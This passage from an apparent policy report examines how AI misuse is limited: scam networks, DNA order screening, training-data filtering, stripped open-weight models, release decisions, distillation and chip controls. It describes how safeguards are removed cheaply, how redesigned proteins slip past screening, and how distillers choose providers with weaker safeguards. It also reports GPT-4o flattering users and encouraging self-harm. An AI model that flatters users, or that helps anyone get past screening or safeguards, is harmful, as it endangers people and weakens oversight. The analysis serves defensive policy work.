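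A scam network that OpenAI called Date Bait illustrates the other limits on attackers. The network, which very likely operated from Cambodia, paid for social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, workers used ChatGPT to translate and write messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' records suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

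OpenAI thinks that the advertisements were a key reason people responded, and that how a scam reaches its targets contributes significantly to its success however much AI it uses. It also acknowledges that the evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons. Producing content probably limited these scammers more than it limited Rybar. A tweet can reach 150,000 people at once, but a romance scam needs a separate conversation with each victim, so before chatbots, scammers needed more staff to talk to more victims.

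An advertising platform could have checked who was paying for the advertisements. Phone companies can block calls that display a false number, and some countries keep registers of the names businesses may use when sending text messages. These checks are less useful after the conversation moves to an encrypted app, and a scammer who starts there avoids them entirely.

Payment is a better place to stop a scam because the criminals can't profit without it. Banks can compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, delay unusual transfers and close accounts that launder money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank also has a reason to find criminals' accounts.

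A name check won't help a victim who believes the false name, and a patient scammer can coach the victim on what to tell the bank. Cryptocurrency avoids the bank's checks once the victim has bought it. The bank can still question the purchase, but it may not know where the money is going next. In another case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had already lost to fraud, then asked for their fees in cryptocurrency.

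### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from its genetic code needs DNA as well as advice. Companies make DNA to order and post it to laboratories. Many compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that anyone ordering a dangerous sequence has a legitimate reason to buy it.

This screening has serious gaps. Many countries don't require it, and companies that screen orders bear a cost that less careful competitors avoid. A company usually can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere, and some laboratories have their own machines for making short pieces of DNA. In a 2024 test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers sent disguised fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. Turning such fragments into a working virus takes considerable skill, but the test showed that the checks were much weaker in practice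 than they were supposed to be.

AI can also make screening less effective. Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but protein design models can propose a new sequence that might do the same job. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used such models to redesign 72 proteins of concern and found that some screening tools missed many of the results. After an upgrade, the tools still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

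Screening also doesn't stop an attack that uses a pathogen taken from nature or ordinary chemicals. Since each measure misses some attacks, using both is better than choosing one. If screening stopped 90% of attempts and a model's refusals stopped half, only 5% would get past both, assuming the failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since an attacker skilled enough to get past screening is also more likely to have another model. Either measure alone is more likely to stop a less skilled attacker.

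### When AI increases volume or quality

Whether a defence lasts depends on what it blocks. Some defences stop a type of attack every time, while others catch only some attempts or rely on a person to review them.

| Defence | If AI multiplies the attempts | If AI improves each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Security keys | Still work | Still work against fake websites |
| Installed patches | Still work | Still work, but attackers may find other flaws |
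| Email filters | More messages get through | Weaker if they rely on clumsy writing |
| Malware signatures | Weaker | Weaker |
| Account bans | Work only if platforms can keep up | Weaker if accounts look more authentic |
| Bank checks | Staff may fall behind | Victims may defend the payment |
| DNA screening | Software can keep up, but staff may not | Weaker against new designs |

An email filter that stops 99% of phishing lets through 100 messages out of 10,000. If attackers send 100,000, it lets through 1,000. To get back to 100, it would have to stop 99.9%, which means cutting its miss rate to a tenth. If every employee uses a security key, attackers can't open an account with a stolen password alone, though the extra messages still waste time and may carry malware.

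Human reviewers reach their limit sooner. A bank might have just enough staff to phone the 1,000 customers a day whose transfers look suspicious. If AI-assisted scams triple that number, 2,000 customers a day get no call, even though each call works as well as before. The bank could hire more staff or hold payments for longer, but both cost money. If guardrails keep opportunistic attackers from adding to these cases, staff have more time for the organised gangs, including those that run their own models.

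## Whether the supply of strippable models can be limited

An attacker who wants to run a private model usually needs someone else to have built one and let the weights out. Few companies can train a strong model, so a measure that changed their behaviour could affect many attackers. A column in Lawfare calls trying to limit the supply "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That world may well arrive, but delaying it can still be useful, and the available measures differ greatly in whom they delay and how much they burden everyone else.

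### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove, and removing them leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can reduce that knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of the training text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models gain most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

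*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied this idea to biological threats. The researchers filtered the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing material. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

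The text used in that test would fill about 2,000 books, and a novice would struggle to collect it. But the computing would cost little. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the attempt took about 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations. One modern AI chip can do that in less than a day, for under $100 at the rental price assumed earlier. A state could spend thousands of times as much, and the test doesn't show whether the filtering would withstand that.

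Filtering may work better in larger models, which matter most. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the model's other abilities. In their largest models, this reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute 7,000-fold would. However, Kimi K3 is more than 1,500 times as large as those models, which had at most 1.8 billion parameters according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

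Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They think it works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and poorly for niche scientific topics or general behaviour such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a model that had never seen an exploit would be bad at helping defenders fix the flaw.

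Developers of specialised biological models have also tried filtering their training data. Evo 2, which works with DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells). Other researchers later retrained it on some of those genomes, which improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody had trained an unfiltered version for comparison, so we can't tell how much the filtering had reduced those abilities.

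Filtering training data also can't control what a user gives the model. An attacker can paste in a scientific paper that was left out of training, and the model can still read it.

When a model is trained without virology, much of the burden falls on honest researchers. A provider can switch off a hosted model's biology filters for a virologist it has checked, but that doesn't help if the model never learned virology. The virologist would have to use a different model or retrain this one, just as an attacker would.

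### Training that resists changes

Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training. This costs less than training a new model from scratch, but the effect doesn't last. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that a few hundred steps of further training can restore the lost ability at negligible cost.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better results by intervening earlier. They filtered out medical text and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting such text while it was learning everything else. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did with filtering alone. Stronger suppression weakened the model's other knowledge somewhat, but this trade-off improved as the models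 grew.

If undoing a filter cost $1,000, a 20-fold increase would raise the price to $20,000. That would put off most hobbyists but few ransomware gangs, and only one gang would have to pay it if it shared the stripped model.

These methods are hard to compare because each research team tends to choose its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make retraining too much trouble.

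Durable safeguards also work only if developers use them. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. As long as a model that strong is so easy to strip, attackers have little reason to try stripping a better-protected one.

### Deciding whether to publish

A developer can test what attackers will get before it publishes a model. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that even these fell short of its threshold for high risk. Such a test is much more informative than one that leaves the refusals in place, though outsiders may still get more out of the model later.

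If the results are worrying, the developer can release the model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company delayed the release of the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Selected security companies and other partners had access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

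Two weeks was probably too short to help much, because organisations install fixes slowly and Commey's baseline favoured a window of 1.72 years. Anthropic's tests showed that the safety work didn't produce strong safeguards either.

Withholding a model can protect people for longer, but only until another company publishes something similar. Anthropic has never published the weights of Mythos Preview, which built a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts in the company's tests on known Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3, whose weights were published less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, built one in 50. One of Anthropic's researchers left GLM-5.3 searching for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several that were previously unknown and built a web page that combined them to read files on a visitor's computer.

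Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They propose tiers of access, with full release only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. A company whose model failed this test could still share it with vetted researchers and defenders. But the rule would need to apply in China as well as in the United States and Europe, and Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025. China's rules dealt mainly with matters such as content control and users' rights.

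A licence cannot replace such a rule. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

Decisions to release model weights need particular care because a developer can't reverse them. In April 2025, an update made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that the company can't do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

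### The case for open weights

Keeping models closed would give a few companies a great deal of power. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models and thinks people should treat the technology as a public good. Vonk, who often recommends self-hosting, says that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model on your own machine. Customers outside the United States had good reason to want that assurance in June, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

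Open weights also help safety research, because outsiders can examine a model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best then available. The wider economic benefits are plausible but poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues had to rely on figures from related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run.

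Both sides of the public argument have large commercial interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, which run on the chips Nvidia sells. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges caution.

Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but some attacks could have gone unrecognised, because a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used and a privately run model leaves no records with a provider. A criminal group might also take more than a month to build a new model into its work.

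### What Hugging Face allows

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 stripped models in July, judging by tags such as "uncensored". Many were still there in November.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether the policy covers a model that will answer any request, including for malicious code, but was not designed for that purpose. In early October, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another version by the same person, who claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. People must accept conditions before downloading that one. A third version, from a different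 uploader, also remained available, although it was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity".

Hugging Face did not respond when Transformer asked why it had removed one model and not the others. If the company decides mainly by names and descriptions, an uploader can keep the same file online by labeling it more discreetly.

The people who make and study stripped models disagree about them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says this merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Weidmann also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Transformer article. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks these models naturally attract criminals but accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws.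 Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how refusals work inside a model, would like people to be able to customise models without removing almost every restriction.

Deleting stripped models would mainly affect casual users, who can't easily run the strongest ones. Someone with a gaming computer can only run a much smaller model, so deleting it would deny them much less. It may be more useful to stop platforms from running large stripped models for paying customers, because those platforms give people without the hardware access to the strongest models.

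Hugging Face could also check the identity of anyone who downloads a stripped version of a very capable model. Researchers would keep their access, and investigators would have a record of who downloaded it. The check couldn't stop someone from passing the file on.

### Copying hosted models through distillation

Even if every American company kept its weights private, a competitor could copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training its own model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. The competitor could leave refusals out of the training data and then publish the weights of a strong model with few safeguards.

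Anthropic reported in September 2026 that distillation can also pass on abilities the copier never targeted. In its own research, models distilled from a leading model could help with dangerous biology and hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic thinks this happens because general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task.

Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its models without permission since February. It gave these figures for five of them:

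| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the counts cover all three months. Of the other two companies, Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models so that it could collect the exchanges.

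According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models'. One customer, who was probably connected to the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi to analyse footage from cameras in Chengdu that had tracked a particular person. Although the customer had chosen a Chinese service, an American company could see the request. Attackers who use somebody else's server can't be sure who can see their requests, even if the advertised model has open weights.

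OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, which the company normally hides from users. The activity seems to have been much smaller. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity but gave no technical evidence.

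The US government supports the general accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

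The accused companies' side is largely missing. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but its article includes no reply, and Anthropic's report includes no response from the companies it names. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, so independent evidence would be valuable. Anthropic said its first accusations, in February, relied on network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity.

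It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to any particular model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly by having it attempt hacking tasks in controlled environments, and that training may have mattered more than any distillation.

### What slows distillation down

Bans have limited effect because the companies can replace their accounts quickly. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, new accounts appeared within hours, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Just Security. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba had a second pool ready.

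Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts together. It also blocks requests that look like distillation and can make suspicious users verify their identity. Claude summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the exchanges less useful for training another model but also makes it harder for honest developers to work out why Claude made a mistake.

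In the most encouraging case, Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results and Z.ai gave up. Anthropic then saw Z.ai employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

This gives guardrails an additional value that the formula for *V* leaves out. When a hosted model refuses to demonstrate an ability, it can be harder for a competitor to build that ability into an open model, which affects attackers who never use the hosted one. But the competitor can learn from whichever provider is least strict. Fable's guardrails may have weakened or delayed GLM-5.3 somewhat, but GLM-5.3 was still nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

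If better defences against distillation lengthened the lag of open models from six months to eight, guardrails could keep each new ability from self-hosting attackers for another two months. No one knows how much these defences lengthen the lag.

### Limits on computing power

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but 64 are enough to run Kimi K3 and about eight to run GLM-5.3. Export limits on advanced chips therefore delay companies that train new models more than they delay attackers who run existing ones.

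Some Chinese developers got around earlier US export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. With one release a year instead of one every six months, the company's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. People who rely on Moonshot's models would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, if each new release were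 as close to the leading models as before.

That would add substantially to the present lag of four to eight months. But the estimate comes from anonymous sources and covers only one company. Attackers could turn to a rival's model, including an American or European one that the rule doesn't affect. Moonshot might also find other ways to get chips, as Gomes expects when governments restrict access without offering an alternative.

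The effect of chip shortages is easy to overestimate. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026), the security executive Pukar Hamal argued that China lacked the advanced chips and data needed for a competitive leading model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months later. The three US agencies say distillation greatly reduces the time and money needed to train such a model, so chip limits will probably work better if American companies also make their models harder to copy.

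Any delay would also affect honest users, because the same Chinese models serve researchers, small businesses and countries that can't train their own. Many of these users might benefit overall if hospitals and software companies used the delay to fix flaws, but if nobody did, they would have worse models for longer.

Cloud companies could affect attackers more directly by checking who rents enough chips to run a large model. Start-ups and university laboratories routinely rent eight chips, though, so most of the customers checked would be honest. The check would also miss anyone who owns the hardware or rents it from a company that doesn't check.
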